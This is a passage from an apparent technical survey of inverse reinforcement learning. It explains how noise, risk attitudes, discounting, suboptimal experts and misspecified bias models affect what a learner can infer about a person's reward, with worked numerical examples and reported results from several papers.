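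In this model, a person's choice can depend on how much she has already collected. Suppose U is the square root and θ is 8. With nothing in hand, she declines the gamble. With 1 in hand, she compares √4 = 2 with (√1 + √9)/2 = 2 and is indifferent, and with more than 1 she accepts. Her switching point falls from 12 towards 6 as her winnings grow, so a learner that knows U can find out more about θ by seeing her choose at different levels of winnings. If the candidates for θ are 7, 10 and 16, she accepts with nothing in hand only if θ is 16, and she declines with 1 in hand only if θ is 7, so the two choices together identify θ.

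Most models in inverse reinforcement learning assume that a person's action depends only on her current state, which rules out choices that also depend on how much reward she has already collected. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step task with monetary rewards, and ten gave answers that depended on how much they had collected so far. This is modest evidence for a model that allows such dependence, since the participants only described what they would do, and careless answers could produce the same pattern.

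Lazzati and Metelli treat the reward as known and try to learn the person's utility function. They find that many utility functions usually fit, even when the person's policy in one environment is fully known. For example, the square root and log(1 + x) both fit someone who declines a gamble when the prize is 8 and takes it when the prize is 16. But if the prize changes to 14, the square root predicts that she will gamble and log(1 + x) predicts that she won't. The two functions also disagree if the prize stays at 16 and the chance of winning drops to 0.45. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such disagreements can arise when either the rewards or the probabilities change. A machine that imitates the person can also go wrong in the same environment, because a policy that is almost the best under one fitting utility function may be much worse under another. The proofs show that these problems can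 occur, but not how common they are.

Choices in several environments help because each one tests a different part of the curve. Suppose a learner offers the person a sure 3 or a chance p of winning 16, and varies p until she is indifferent. She becomes indifferent at p = 0.43 if U is the square root, and at 0.49 if it is log(1 + x). This p equals U(3)/U(16), so repeating the exercise with other sure amounts traces out the whole curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a person's optimal policies under all possible rewards and transition probabilities determine U uniquely. No learner could collect that much data, but their experiments suggest that fewer environments also help. When the data came from one environment, their algorithm for finding a utility function that fits worked best with very large adjustments, which they attribute to the large number of functions that fit. With several simulated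 environments, it sometimes needed much smaller adjustments, presumably because fewer functions fit.

### One refusal, three explanations

A cautious choice can come from a dislike of risk, a strong dislike of the bad outcome, or an overestimate of its probability. Even unlimited data of one kind may not distinguish these. Suppose three people each choose between a sure 3 and a fair coin flip that gives θ for heads and 0 for tails. The first values x at √x. The second is risk-neutral, except that she values getting nothing at −6. The third is risk-neutral but thinks the coin lands heads only a quarter of the time. All three gamble when θ is above 12 and decline when it is below, so a learner that only sees θ vary can't tell them apart.

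Other changes to the gamble do separate them. The table gives the value of θ above which each person gambles.

| Version of the gamble | Values x at √x | Dreads getting nothing | Thinks heads is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Sure amount raised from 3 to 6 | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 added to every outcome | 6.8 | 6 | 12 |
| Prize paid on tails instead | 12 | 12 | 4 |

A test without any chance in it can isolate how bad a person finds the bad outcome. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a person's utility function has no effect on her choices when every action has a certain result. Suppose each person can either go home with nothing or do an unpleasant job that leaves her worse off by 4 overall. The one who dreads getting nothing takes the job, because −4 is better than the −6 she assigns to getting nothing, and the other two refuse.

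Moving the prize to tails exposes a fixed false belief about the coin, but not the pessimism of someone who thinks that whichever side pays her is unlikely to come up. In every version of the gamble, she chooses as would someone who knows the odds and judges gambles by their worst two-thirds. To distinguish them, a learner would need other evidence, such as what she says the odds are, or whether she chooses differently after seeing the coin land many times. Experimenters can reduce the problem by telling people the odds, as Lazzati and Metelli did when they gave their participants complete information about the task.

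If beliefs are accurate, the remaining problem is to separate attitudes to risk from costs. Lazzati and Metelli call learning both together the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and leave it for future work. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, an earlier paper by Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), shows that this requires possible outcomes with at least three different costs. With only two, everyone chooses the action with the smallest chance of the worse outcome, whatever their attitude to risk, so that attitude can't be inferred from their choices.

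When outcomes can have three different costs, a learner that sets the probabilities can distinguish a person's risk attitude from the costs she assigns. Suppose a large loss costs 1, no loss costs 0, and the learner is unsure about the cost of a moderate loss. The person might be risk-neutral and put this cost at 0.3, or she might judge each option by its worst quarter of outcomes and put it at 0.5. If she has to choose between a 60 per cent chance of the moderate loss and a 20 per cent chance of the large one, she will risk the moderate loss under either description. If the chances are 10 and 4 per cent, she will still risk the moderate loss if she is risk-neutral, because its expected cost is 0.03, against 0.04 for the large loss. If she judges by the worst quarter, she will risk the large loss, because its average cost over that quarter is 0.16, against 0.20 for the moderate loss.

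Cheng and colleagues prove that a question of this kind exists for any two different combinations of costs and risk attitude, within a broad family of coherent risk measures. In problems that continue over time, such questions can also reveal an unknown discount factor. If the learner keeps asking random questions, the probability it assigns to the true combination approaches 1, and in their simulations well-chosen questions raised that probability much faster. The proofs assume a finite list of candidates that includes the true one, and a person who knows the odds and always chooses what is best by her own standard. Because the learner must be able to ask questions, the results suit an investment adviser's questionnaire better than a learner that can only watch.

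Separating the explanations matters because they call for different help. Suppose a machine has to choose on behalf of the three people when θ is 8 and the coin is fair. It should gamble for the person who thinks heads is unlikely, since the gamble is worth 4 on average and she declines only because she is wrong about the coin. It should take the sure 3 for the person who dreads getting nothing, since the gamble is worth only 1 to her. For the person with the square root, the answer depends on whether her caution is part of what she wants. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, she is irrational if her reward is the amount itself and rational if her reward is its square root. Lazzati and Metelli treat her as an optimal agent with a curved utility function, as expected utility theory does. She makes the same choice in this gamble under all of these descriptions, so observing it cannot show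 which one the machine should act on.

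## Random errors and demonstrators of unequal skill

Impatience, caution and mistaken beliefs about chance move the point at which a person switches from one option to another. Random error leaves that point in place but makes the person sometimes choose the worse option on either side of it. If these errors are rarer when more is at stake, their frequency shows how much better the better option is, whereas the choices of someone who never errs show only which option is better.

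### Error rates as measurements

Chan and colleagues prove this for a problem with one state and two actions. The first action pays θ, a whole number of at least 1, and the second pays nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so her behaviour carries no information about θ. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes it with probability

P(better action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ))

If β is 1, this probability is 73 per cent when θ is 1, 88 per cent when θ is 2 and 95 per cent when θ is 3. Each θ gives a different probability, so a learner that knows β and the probability can work out θ exactly. The mutual information is therefore log|Θ|, which is all of the learner's initial uncertainty, however many candidates there are.

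Similarly, on the 5 × 5 grid from their simulations, a rational person moves the same way whether the two reward cells are worth 1 each or 4 each. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 100 behaves more like the rational person when the cells are worth 4, because the differences in value between her moves are larger. She picks the worse of two moves 27 per cent of the time if their values differ by 0.01, but only 2 per cent if they differ by 0.04.

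The proof assumes the learner knows the probability of each action, but a real learner has to estimate it by counting. If θ is equally likely to be 1 or 2 and β is 1, seeing one choice lowers the learner's average log loss only from 0.69 to 0.67. After 100 choices the two values of θ are easy to tell apart, because the demonstrator will have taken the worse action about 27 times if θ is 1 and about 12 times if θ is 2.

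Large rewards are much harder to distinguish. In 100,000 choices, a person with β at 1 makes about 4.5 errors if θ is 10 and about 1.7 if θ is 11. A learner that counted these errors and picked the more likely of the two values would be wrong about one time in five. The proof holds for arbitrarily large θ, but nobody could collect enough data to recover a θ of 50.

A noisier person would be more helpful here. With β at 0.1, she takes the worse action 27 per cent of the time if θ is 10 and 25 per cent if it is 11. Over 100,000 choices, she would make about 1,900 fewer errors if θ were 11, compared with random variation of about 140. If the learner already knows θ roughly, the information one choice gives about the exact value of θ is proportional to β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. This is zero when β is 0 and shrinks towards zero as β becomes very large. It peaks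 when βθ is about 2.4, where the person errs about 8 per cent of the time. The most informative β is therefore intermediate and depends on the stakes, which fits the earlier finding that an intermediate β did best in the random MDPs.

All of this depends on the kind of error. Suppose someone's hand slips one time in ten, whatever the stakes. She takes the better action 90 per cent of the time at every θ, so we can't learn the size of θ from her errors. Skalse and colleagues point out that many kinds of decision noise lack the property that makes Boltzmann errors so informative.

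Even when errors become rarer as the stakes rise, the learner needs to know how quickly. Suppose it replaces the Boltzmann curve with a model that has normally distributed noise and also gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the better option at θ = 1. The two models differ by only a percentage point at θ = 2. But if a person errs once in a thousand choices, the Boltzmann model implies a θ of 6.9 and the other model implies 5.0. Telling the two models apart would take a great many choices at known stakes.

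### What the frequencies determine

Under Boltzmann rationality, the relative frequency of any two actions in the same state gives the difference between their Q-values:

log [ P(a) / P(b) ] = β × ( Q(a) − Q(b) )

Suppose the commuter can also walk home, and the train is worth 7.56 to her, the bus 7 and walking 5. With β at 1, she takes the train on 61 per cent of evenings and the bus on 35 per cent, and walks on 5 per cent. From these figures, a learner can calculate that the train beats the bus by 0.56 and the bus beats walking by 2. An optimal commuter would take the train every evening, so a learner watching her could not tell whether she would rather take the bus or walk if the trains stopped running.

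Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that a complete Boltzmann policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change: potential shaping, and any change that leaves each action's expected reward the same, such as rewarding the commuter more for catching her connection and correspondingly less for missing it. Neither kind affects how policies rank in the environment where the learner observed her. A complete optimal policy determines which policies are best, but Skalse and Abate prove in their 2024 paper that it does not determine how the others rank in any environment except one with a single state and two actions.

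That exception is the environment in Chan and colleagues' proof, so the only information the Boltzmann demonstrator's errors add is the size of θ. This is as little use here as it was for the planner that worked as a code. The commuter who can also walk is a more convincing example of useful noise, because her errors reveal how she ranks options that an optimal person would never take.

A learner also can't determine the size of θ without being given β. The probability in the proof depends only on the product βθ, so a careful person with little at stake can behave exactly like a careless person with a lot at stake. For example, a person errs as often when θ is 2 and β is 1 as when θ is 1 and β is 2. No amount of data can distinguish these cases, so the proposition holds only if the learner is given β.

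Whatever β is, the learner can infer the ratios between differences in reward. For example, it can tell that the train's advantage over the bus is 0.28 times the bus's advantage over walking. If it already knows one difference in the person's own units, it can recover the rest. If it knows that the bus is worth 7 and walking 5, it can infer from the relative frequency of those two choices that β is 1, and then that the train is worth 7.56.

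A learner that assumes the wrong β misjudges the size of the differences in reward between options. If it assumes β is 1 when it is actually 2, it infers differences twice as large as the true ones. Skalse and Abate prove that the learner still ranks policies correctly if it has unlimited data and no restriction on the reward functions it considers.

### Estimating β from people

A wrong β can harm reward inference much more when there are only a few observations. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in gridworlds where the reward depends on the colours of the cells. They discretised the possible rewards into 1,000 candidates and simulated people who gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories, or watched a robot's planned route and said when it should stop.

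To estimate β, the researchers gave each simulated person four known rewards to pursue, collected five responses to each, and found the β that made her responses most probable. Then they gave her a reward that the learner didn't know, collected five more responses and inferred the reward. They judged the inference by how much true reward a robot lost when it followed the learner's average estimate.

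When the simulated people were very noisy, learners with the fitted β lost much less than those that assumed a β of 1, and did about as well as those that knew the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The default of 1 is also arbitrary, because doubling all the reward values halves the β that describes the same behaviour.

The commuter example shows how lopsided the harm from assuming the wrong β can be. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the discount is 0.9, the commuter can take only the train or the bus, and her true β is 0.5. The average log loss after one journey depends on the β the learner assumes.

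| Assumed β | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.63 |
| 2.5 | 1.17 |

The starting level is 0.69. A learner that assumes β is a fifth of its true value wastes more than half of the little information available. One that assumes β is five times its true value ends up much worse informed than if it had watched no journeys. With enough journeys, all three learners would settle on the right θ.

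Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three short propositions. One is that when a person picks an option worse than the best by some amount, the learner assigns that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × amount) under the true reward. This bound falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. With two options and a shortfall of 2, the probability is 0.12 at an assumed β of 1 and about 0.00005 at an assumed β of 5, so a single mistake can lead the learner to nearly rule out the true reward. Another proposition is that a higher assumed β makes the learner more confident, because it concentrates belief on the rewards under which the observed choice was best.

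The remaining proposition, that the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β if the person never errs, is false in general. A maximum-likelihood estimate is one that makes the observed choice as probable as possible, and the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula for that probability. In the one-state problem, a correct choice has probability 0.73 if θ is 1 and 0.88 if θ is 2, so θ = 2 fits better even when the true value is 1. However, the best of n options has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward, whatever β the learner assumes, which is enough to explain why a low guess for β is fairly safe.

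They advise guessing a low β when no good estimate is available. This suits a learner that needs to find good behaviour, but it can mislead one that needs to estimate the size of a reward. For example, if the true values of β and θ are both 1, a learner that assumes β is 0.5 and considers only θ = 1 and θ = 2 will become increasingly certain that θ is 2.

Some older methods make no allowance for random error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes margin methods, which look for a reward under which the demonstration beats every alternative by a fixed amount. Real demonstrations are sometimes suboptimal, and in those cases the true reward does not meet this condition.

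### Which question to ask a careless person

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback is worth collecting. A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because it is a choice among all possible routes rather than between two. Ghosal and colleagues found that it does when people are careful, but that comparisons reveal more when people are careless.

Suppose there are 100 routes and four equally likely rewards. Under each reward, a different one of four routes is worth 1 and every other route is worth nothing, so 96 routes are useless under all four rewards. If β is 10, a demonstrator almost always chooses the right route, and her demonstration lowers the log loss by 1.38, while a comparison between two of the four useful routes lowers it by only 0.35. If β is 1, she chooses a useless route 94 per cent of the time, and her demonstration lowers the log loss by less than 0.01.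 The comparison lowers it by 0.06 because it doesn't include any useless routes.

A learner with the wrong β may therefore ask the wrong questions as well as misread the answers. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set β at 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed a β of 1 for both overrated the demonstrations and underrated the comparisons, so knowing the correct values was especially important for deciding what to ask.

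They also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for demonstrating were slippery, so errors were common. For each reward, the learner fitted β to the person's responses to the other four. Fitting β improved the learner's estimates from demonstrations but made little difference to its estimates from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to use.

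The study had only seven participants, and the experimenters deliberately made one task hard, so it shows that a default β can fail badly but not how often it does in ordinary use. The method also works only if people can pursue a reward that someone else assigns them. Ghosal and colleagues describe estimating β without assigning a reward as an open problem, although a learner could in principle infer β and the reward together.

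### Noise in pairwise comparisons

Reward models for training language models usually rely on the same assumption about noise. A rater chooses between two answers, and the difference between the answers' rewards takes the place of θ.

Skalse and colleagues show that a rater who never errs reveals only how the options rank, even with unlimited comparisons. If the rater instead errs as the Boltzmann formula predicts, and the learner knows β, unlimited comparisons also reveal how much the options differ in reward.

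The distances between the values of outcomes matter whenever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a learner asks the commuter to compare getting home early, at an intermediate time and late, which are worth 10, 7 and 2 to her. If she were noiseless, she would give the same answers whether the intermediate time was worth 7 or 9. But ignoring discounting, the train is worth 8.4 to her on average, so she should take the train if the intermediate time is worth 7 and the bus if it is worth 9. With Boltzmann noise and a β of 1, she prefers early to intermediate in 95 per cent of comparisons if the intermediate time is worth 7, and in 73 per cent if it is worth 9. A learner could therefore use the frequency of her answers to work out which to recommend.

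Skalse and colleagues add that this advantage relies heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. The learner needs many repetitions of each comparison to estimate how often the answer changes. If each comparison appears only once, the learner must pool evidence from comparisons it treats as similar, and any error in that grouping affects its estimates.

Disagreement between raters can also look like noise. If 73 per cent of raters always prefer answer A and the rest always prefer answer B, their pooled comparisons look like those of a single rater with β at 1 whose reward for A is 1 higher than for B. A learner that assumes a single noisy rater would infer a mild shared preference that none of these people has, although asking raters the same question twice would expose the mistake.

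A rater's systematic error doesn't average out. If a rater with β = 1 treats the longer of two equally good answers as if it were better by 1, a reward model trained on her choices without correcting for this bias adds 1 to the longer answer's reward.

### Suboptimal experts

A learner can learn about distances without assuming a particular kind of noise if it is told roughly how well each demonstrator performs. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team with professionals, test drivers and trainees. Their learner observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and is given an upper limit ξ on how much less total reward each weaker expert earns than the optimal one from any starting state.

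In the simplest case, the optimal expert takes action A₁ in some state and a weaker expert takes A₂. The optimal expert's choice shows that the reward for A₁ is at least as high as the reward for A₂. The weaker expert's choice shows that the difference is at most ξ, the limit on how much she can lose. If both rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the optimal expert's choice alone rules out half of the possible pairs. Adding a weaker expert with ξ at 0.1 leaves just under a tenth of all pairs.

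More generally, suppose a weaker expert visits a state d times on average, with later visits discounted, and takes an action there with probability p. If the optimal expert never takes that action, its value can fall short of the best by at most

ξ / (d × p)

So a weaker expert helps only if she fairly often does something that the optimal expert doesn't, while still performing close to optimally. If she takes the action one time in ten, visits the state once and has a ξ of 0.1, the formula allows a shortfall of 1, which is ten times the limit for someone who takes the action every time. A demonstrator who performs very badly, with a very large ξ, adds nothing.

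Poiani and colleagues do not require the weaker experts to follow the Boltzmann formula, or even to make their mistakes at random. But ξ serves much the same purpose as β did, because it gives the learner a scale for converting mistakes into distances. It is measured in units of the reward that the learner is trying to infer, so someone has to know how much reward a trainee's errors lose before knowing exactly what the drivers value. They take these limits as given.

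The extra precision can also take more data. Poiani and colleagues calculate how many samples a learner needs to estimate the set of compatible rewards to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, with S states and A actions, any method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

S × A × [ S + log(1/δ) ] / [ ε²(1 − γ)² ]

This much is necessary even with the optimal expert alone. Weaker experts can bring a second requirement. Let p_min be the smallest probability with which they take their actions, and let q be the largest ξ divided by p_min. Poiani and colleagues show that, in some problems where q is below 1, the learner also needs at least the order of

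q² × S × log(1/δ) / ( ε² × p_min )

When p_min is small, the second requirement can exceed the first, because estimating how often someone takes a rare action requires many observations. If q is at most 1, a simple method that samples every state and action equally often matches both requirements up to constant and logarithmic factors. A learner could avoid the second requirement by ignoring the weaker experts, but it would then be left with the larger set of rewards. The calculation also assumes the learner can ask what every expert would do in any state, which would tell it far more than watching them drive.

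### Experts with different discounts or surroundings

Several demonstrators can also help when all of them act well by their own standards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) showed that two people who share a reward but discount the future differently or act in different environments can reveal that reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gave a test for when this works.

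Their experts follow a close relative of Boltzmann rationality, in which a person also values keeping her choices varied. If λ is the strength of that wish and π is her policy, her reward must have the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here v gives a value to each state, and any v produces a reward that fits the expert's behaviour, so one expert leaves |S| free numbers, one for each state. A second expert with the same reward has her own formula, with her own v, discount and transition probabilities. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each combination of state and action, with 2|S| unknowns in total. Rolland and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent. The one remaining degree of freedom is the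 constant, which affects no decision.

Two experts who differ only in their discounts pass the test if their actions have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next. They fail if some part of the situation changes regardless of what they do. Suppose one reward gives the commuter an extra 5 on every sunny day and another does not. Choice of transport doesn't affect the weather, so she behaves the same under both rewards, and so would a more patient commuter or one in another city. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward cannot be recovered in such cases, however many experts are observed. They note that these cases are common in economics, where market prices and customer demand often move independently of any one person.

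This failure matters little when the machine can't change the weather either, because it then has no use for knowing how much the commuter enjoys sunshine. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment even if the learner hasn't fully identified the experts' reward. The assumption that the experts share one reward is harder to relax. If a patient commuter and an impatient one also differ in how much they value an early evening, the learner will either attribute that difference to something else or find that the equations have no solution.

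### People who are still learning

One person can provide some of the same variety if she changes over time. An experienced commuter who never takes the tram shows only that it is no better than her usual route. A newcomer may try it several times before giving it up, and how quickly she gives it up is evidence of how much she dislikes it. Her early journeys also show her reactions to places she later avoids.

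*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes a setting in which the observer sees a series of policies as a novice improves, with sample trajectories from each, and looks for a reward that explains every change from one policy to the next. In the one-state problem, for example, suppose a novice starts by choosing either action half the time, and then adjusts her log odds of choosing the better action in proportion to how much a small adjustment would raise her expected reward. That rate is θ × p(1 − p), or θ/4 at the start. If the constant of proportionality is 1, one adjustment raises her probability of choosing the better action to 56 per cent when θ is 1 and to 73 per cent when θ is 4. Once she always takes the better action, her behaviour is the same in both cases.

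The novice's learning speed now has the role that β had before. A novice with θ = 1 who learns four times as fast as one with θ = 4 takes the same first step. A real observer would also see only the novice's actions, and would have to infer each policy from them before she moved on to the next.

Giles and Chan tested how much it matters if a machine models someone's learning incorrectly. When the demonstrator was still learning, a machine that assumed she followed a fixed policy made worse inferences about her reward. Modeling her as learning was usually enough, even with the wrong parameters. They suggest that this approach could apply to recommender systems, whose users may not know how much they enjoy a kind of music until they have tried it.

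## What happens when the bias model is wrong

If the learner knows that the person at the fork discounts at 0.5, watching her choose lowers its average log loss from 1.10 to 0.46. Suppose the learner instead makes the field's default assumption, that she discounts at 0.99 and departs from optimal choice only through Boltzmann noise (β = 1). She still goes far when θ is 0 and near when θ is 1 or 4.

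In the learner's model, the far goal is worth 9.51 at the fork and the near goal is worth 0.99 × θ, so

P(near | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(9.51 − 0.99θ))

The three values of θ were equally likely at the start, so when she goes near, the learner divides each of these probabilities by their sum.

| θ | Value of near goal | Assumed chance that she goes near | Probability of θ after she does |
|---|---|---|---|
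| 0 | 0 | 0.007% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.020% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 3.96 | 0.387% | 93.4% |

If θ is 4, the log loss is 0.07. If θ is 1, she makes the same choice and the learner draws the same conclusion, but the log loss is 3.03. If θ is 0, she goes far. The learner expected that at every θ, so its probabilities barely change and the log loss stays at 1.10. The average is (0.07 + 3.03 + 1.10) / 3 = 1.40, which is worse than the 1.10 the learner would have had without watching her.

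The learner treats going near as a mistake whatever θ is, so it favours the θ at which that mistake would lose the least reward. Its model gives going near an overall chance of about 1 in 720, but Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between the chances under the three values of θ, so the result doesn't show that the model fits badly. A learner that compared the model with an alternative would detect the poor fit. If it had given the correct planner a prior probability of 1 per cent, a single near choice would have raised that to 83 per cent.

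### Why confident error costs more than ignorance

Log loss rises more when the probability of the true θ falls than it drops when that probability rises by the same amount. Raising the learner's probability for the true θ from one third to 0.93 reduces log loss by 1.03, while lowering it from one third to 0.05 increases log loss by 1.94. Starting from one third, the reduction can never exceed 1.10, because log loss cannot fall below zero, but the increase has no upper limit.

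When she goes near, the learner is right to almost rule out θ = 0, so it can be somewhat overconfident and still do at least as well on average as a learner that kept its prior. This would hold if it divided its probability between 4 and 1 in any ratio up to about 87 to 13.

More observations make the result worse. If θ is 1, the person goes near every time, and each repetition multiplies the odds in favour of θ = 4 by about 19. The average log loss rises from 2.35 after two choices to 5.31 after five. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound for a related case, in which the demonstrator's behaviour fits a reward slightly different from her own. More demonstrations reduce the learner's other errors but not the error caused by this difference. A wrong β is less serious in that setting because it only rescales the inferred reward.

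### Assuming noise for every bias

Chan and colleagues measured this kind of harm in their 20 random MDPs. They gave one learner the correct planner for each demonstrator and another a Boltzmann model with β = 10 for all of them. The Boltzmann model could leave the learner worse off than if it had kept its prior. The damage from using it was also much larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases. When building a learner, identifying a person's bias therefore matters more than whether that bias is informative.

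The same harm appeared in the motorway merge, where only the drivers with short planning horizons left the road to overtake. This is probably because a learner that assumes a seven-step horizon would have to treat the swerve as an error. It would then infer the speed weight under which that error loses the least reward, which is the largest of the four weights, even if a smaller one was enough to make the driver leave the road.

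Repeated mistakes probably added to the problem in the random MDPs. With β at 10, the model assigns a 5 per cent probability to an action worth 0.3 less than the alternative, and it treats each such choice as independent. But a person with a systematic bias makes the same choice every time she returns to the state. After five visits, the probability of the whole sequence under the model is about 1 in 4 million.

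Assuming β = 10 means being very sure that people rarely err, and a looser assumption might have done less damage. At the fork, a learner that wrongly assumes a discount of 0.99 has an average log loss of 10.27 if it also assumes β = 10, compared with 1.40 for β = 1 and 1.01 for β = 0.3. The comparison with β = 10 therefore combines the harm from missing the bias with the harm from being too sure that people rarely err. Lowering β is still no substitute for the right model, because even a β of 0.3, which is about the best choice here, gives the learner only a seventh of the improvement that the correct discount would.

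### A walker who sees only one reward

Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a walker on their icy grid, which has one reward near the bottom and another further away at the top. The walker plans at most four steps ahead, so she never considers the top reward and walks to the bottom one. A Boltzmann demonstrator would take that route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise therefore infers that she is roughly indifferent or prefers the bottom reward, although she never compared the two.

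A simplified calculation shows how large the loss can get. Suppose each reward is a whole number from 0 to 4. The learner ignores the ice and the distances, and models the walk as a Boltzmann choice between the two rewards with β = 10. After she walks to the bottom, the learner assigns 8 per cent probability to each of the ten settings in which the bottom reward is larger, 4 per cent to each of the five ties, and almost none to the other ten. If the bottom reward is actually 1 and the top one is 4, the log loss is 32.5.

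A learner with the correct planning horizon for her would have ruled out only a bottom reward of zero, leaving 20 settings and a log loss of 3.00, slightly below the starting 3.22. The Boltzmann learner's log loss, averaged over those 20 settings, is 7.7. At the fork, the wrong model distorted useful information in her short-sighted choice. Here, it leads the learner to treat a walk that contains almost no information as strong evidence.

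### Wrong beliefs and wrong decisions

A high log loss doesn't always lead to bad decisions. In the earlier example where the far goal became reachable only one time in five, a robot that knew the person's discount averaged 2.28 by going to the near goal whenever she did. The misled learner overestimates θ when she goes to the near goal, so it goes there too and does equally well.

If the far goal is instead reachable three times in ten, going far is worth 2.85 on average. A robot with only the prior and a robot with the right model both always go far. The robot with the wrong model goes near whenever the person did, because it infers that the near goal is probably worth 4, so it averages only 2.60. Its belief is just as wrong in the previous case, but there the error doesn't change its decision.

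*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* measured the harm in this second way. Simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The learner assumed that they either were optimal or followed the Boltzmann formula. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred reward and recorded the true reward this earned as a percentage of the maximum. They tested each bias with and without added Boltzmann noise.

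| Demonstrator's bias | No noise; learner assumes optimal | No noise; learner assumes Boltzmann | Noisy; learner assumes optimal | Noisy; learner assumes Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 73.9 | 8.5 | 90.7 |
| Naïve hyperbolic discounting | 86.4 | 74.4 | 52.8 | 77.3 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounting | 87.5 | 77.1 | 51.5 | 74.5 |
| Short planning horizon | 82.8 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 90.8 |
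| Overconfidence | 87.5 | 70.7 | 7.0 | 84.1 |
| Underconfidence | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 91.3 |

When the demonstrators made no random errors, ignoring their biases lowered the learner's score by at most 4.5 percentage points. Much of the remaining shortfall came from the learner's approximate planning, since a learner with exact planning reached 98.1 per cent for the optimal demonstrator. Ignoring noise lowered scores far more, to below 10 per cent for two of the noisy demonstrators.

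Shah and colleagues suggest that the task itself explains why the losses were mild. If a biased demonstrator ends up on the best square, a learner that assumes she is optimal can identify that square, and going there and staying earns nearly all the available reward. The same wrong assumption would lose more reward in a task that required trade-offs between several rewards. Even on these grids, the loss was substantial when the demonstrators were noisy hyperbolic discounters. The learner that assumed plain Boltzmann noise earned 77.3 and 74.5 per cent, while one that first learned how the demonstrators planned, from tasks with known rewards, earned more than 98 per cent.

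### Training on biased comparisons

Horter and colleagues found a severe version of the same harm in a language model. They took about 29,000 test questions designed to expose cognitive biases and paired the correct answer to each with a biased one. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these preferences with β fixed at 1, and used it to train the language model. The share of questions the language model answered correctly fell from 42.4 per cent before this training to 1.8 per cent afterwards.

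Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 led to the same collapse because, under the Boltzmann formula, the choice of a positive β changes the size of the fitted difference in reward but not which answer gets the higher reward. If raters choose the biased answer three times in four, the fitted rewards satisfy β × (difference in reward) = ln 3, so the difference is 1.1 when β is 1 and 11 when β is 0.1. The biased answer gets the higher reward in both cases, and the language model learns to produce it. When half the simulated preferences favoured each answer, the fixed-β model scored 47.9 per cent, so the harm came from most preferences favouring the wrong answer.

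The remedy was to lower β for each comparison that another language model judged likely to reflect a bias, so that those comparisons counted for less. With the same three-to-one preferences, accuracy rose to 67.6 per cent. This method mostly discards the affected evidence, whereas a learner with a correct planner can extract information from the bias. The raters were simulated and every question had a known answer, so the result shows how badly training can go when most preferences share an error, but not how often real raters produce such data.

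### The right kind of bias at the wrong strength

Nobody can measure a person's short-sightedness exactly, so Chan and colleagues also tested learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong parameter value. In many but not all cases, these learners still inferred the reward much better than learners that assumed Boltzmann noise.

The fork shows both the benefit and its limits. The person discounts at 0.5 and makes no random errors. The learner assumes β = 1 and various discounts.

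| Assumed discount | Probability of θ = 1 after she goes near | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 1.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.40 |

Assuming a discount of 0.7 works almost as well as assuming the correct one. Assuming 0.9 allows for some short-sightedness and works better than assuming 0.99, but the learner still does worse than if it had kept its prior. So when the standard noise model is itself harmful, a bias model can outperform it and still be harmful.

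The noise in the learner's model raises the log loss from 0.46 to 0.89 even when the assumed discount is correct, but it also prevents an infinite log loss when the discount is wrong. If the learner instead assumed, correctly, that she never errs, any assumed discount above zero and below about 0.56 would give the ideal 0.46, because the learner would still expect her to go near only when θ is 1 or 4. At 0.7, the learner would expect her to go near only when θ is 4. It would then give the true value a probability of zero whenever θ was 1, making the log loss infinite.

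Assuming a bias that the person doesn't have also does harm. If she actually discounts at 0.99, she goes to the far goal at every θ, so her choice reveals nothing about θ. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.5 and β = 1 treats that choice as evidence that the near goal is worth little. Its average log loss rises to 1.24, while a learner that assumes noise around a discount of 0.99 stays at 1.10. Assuming short-sightedness is therefore not a safe default when a person's bias is unknown.

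### Confusing one bias with another

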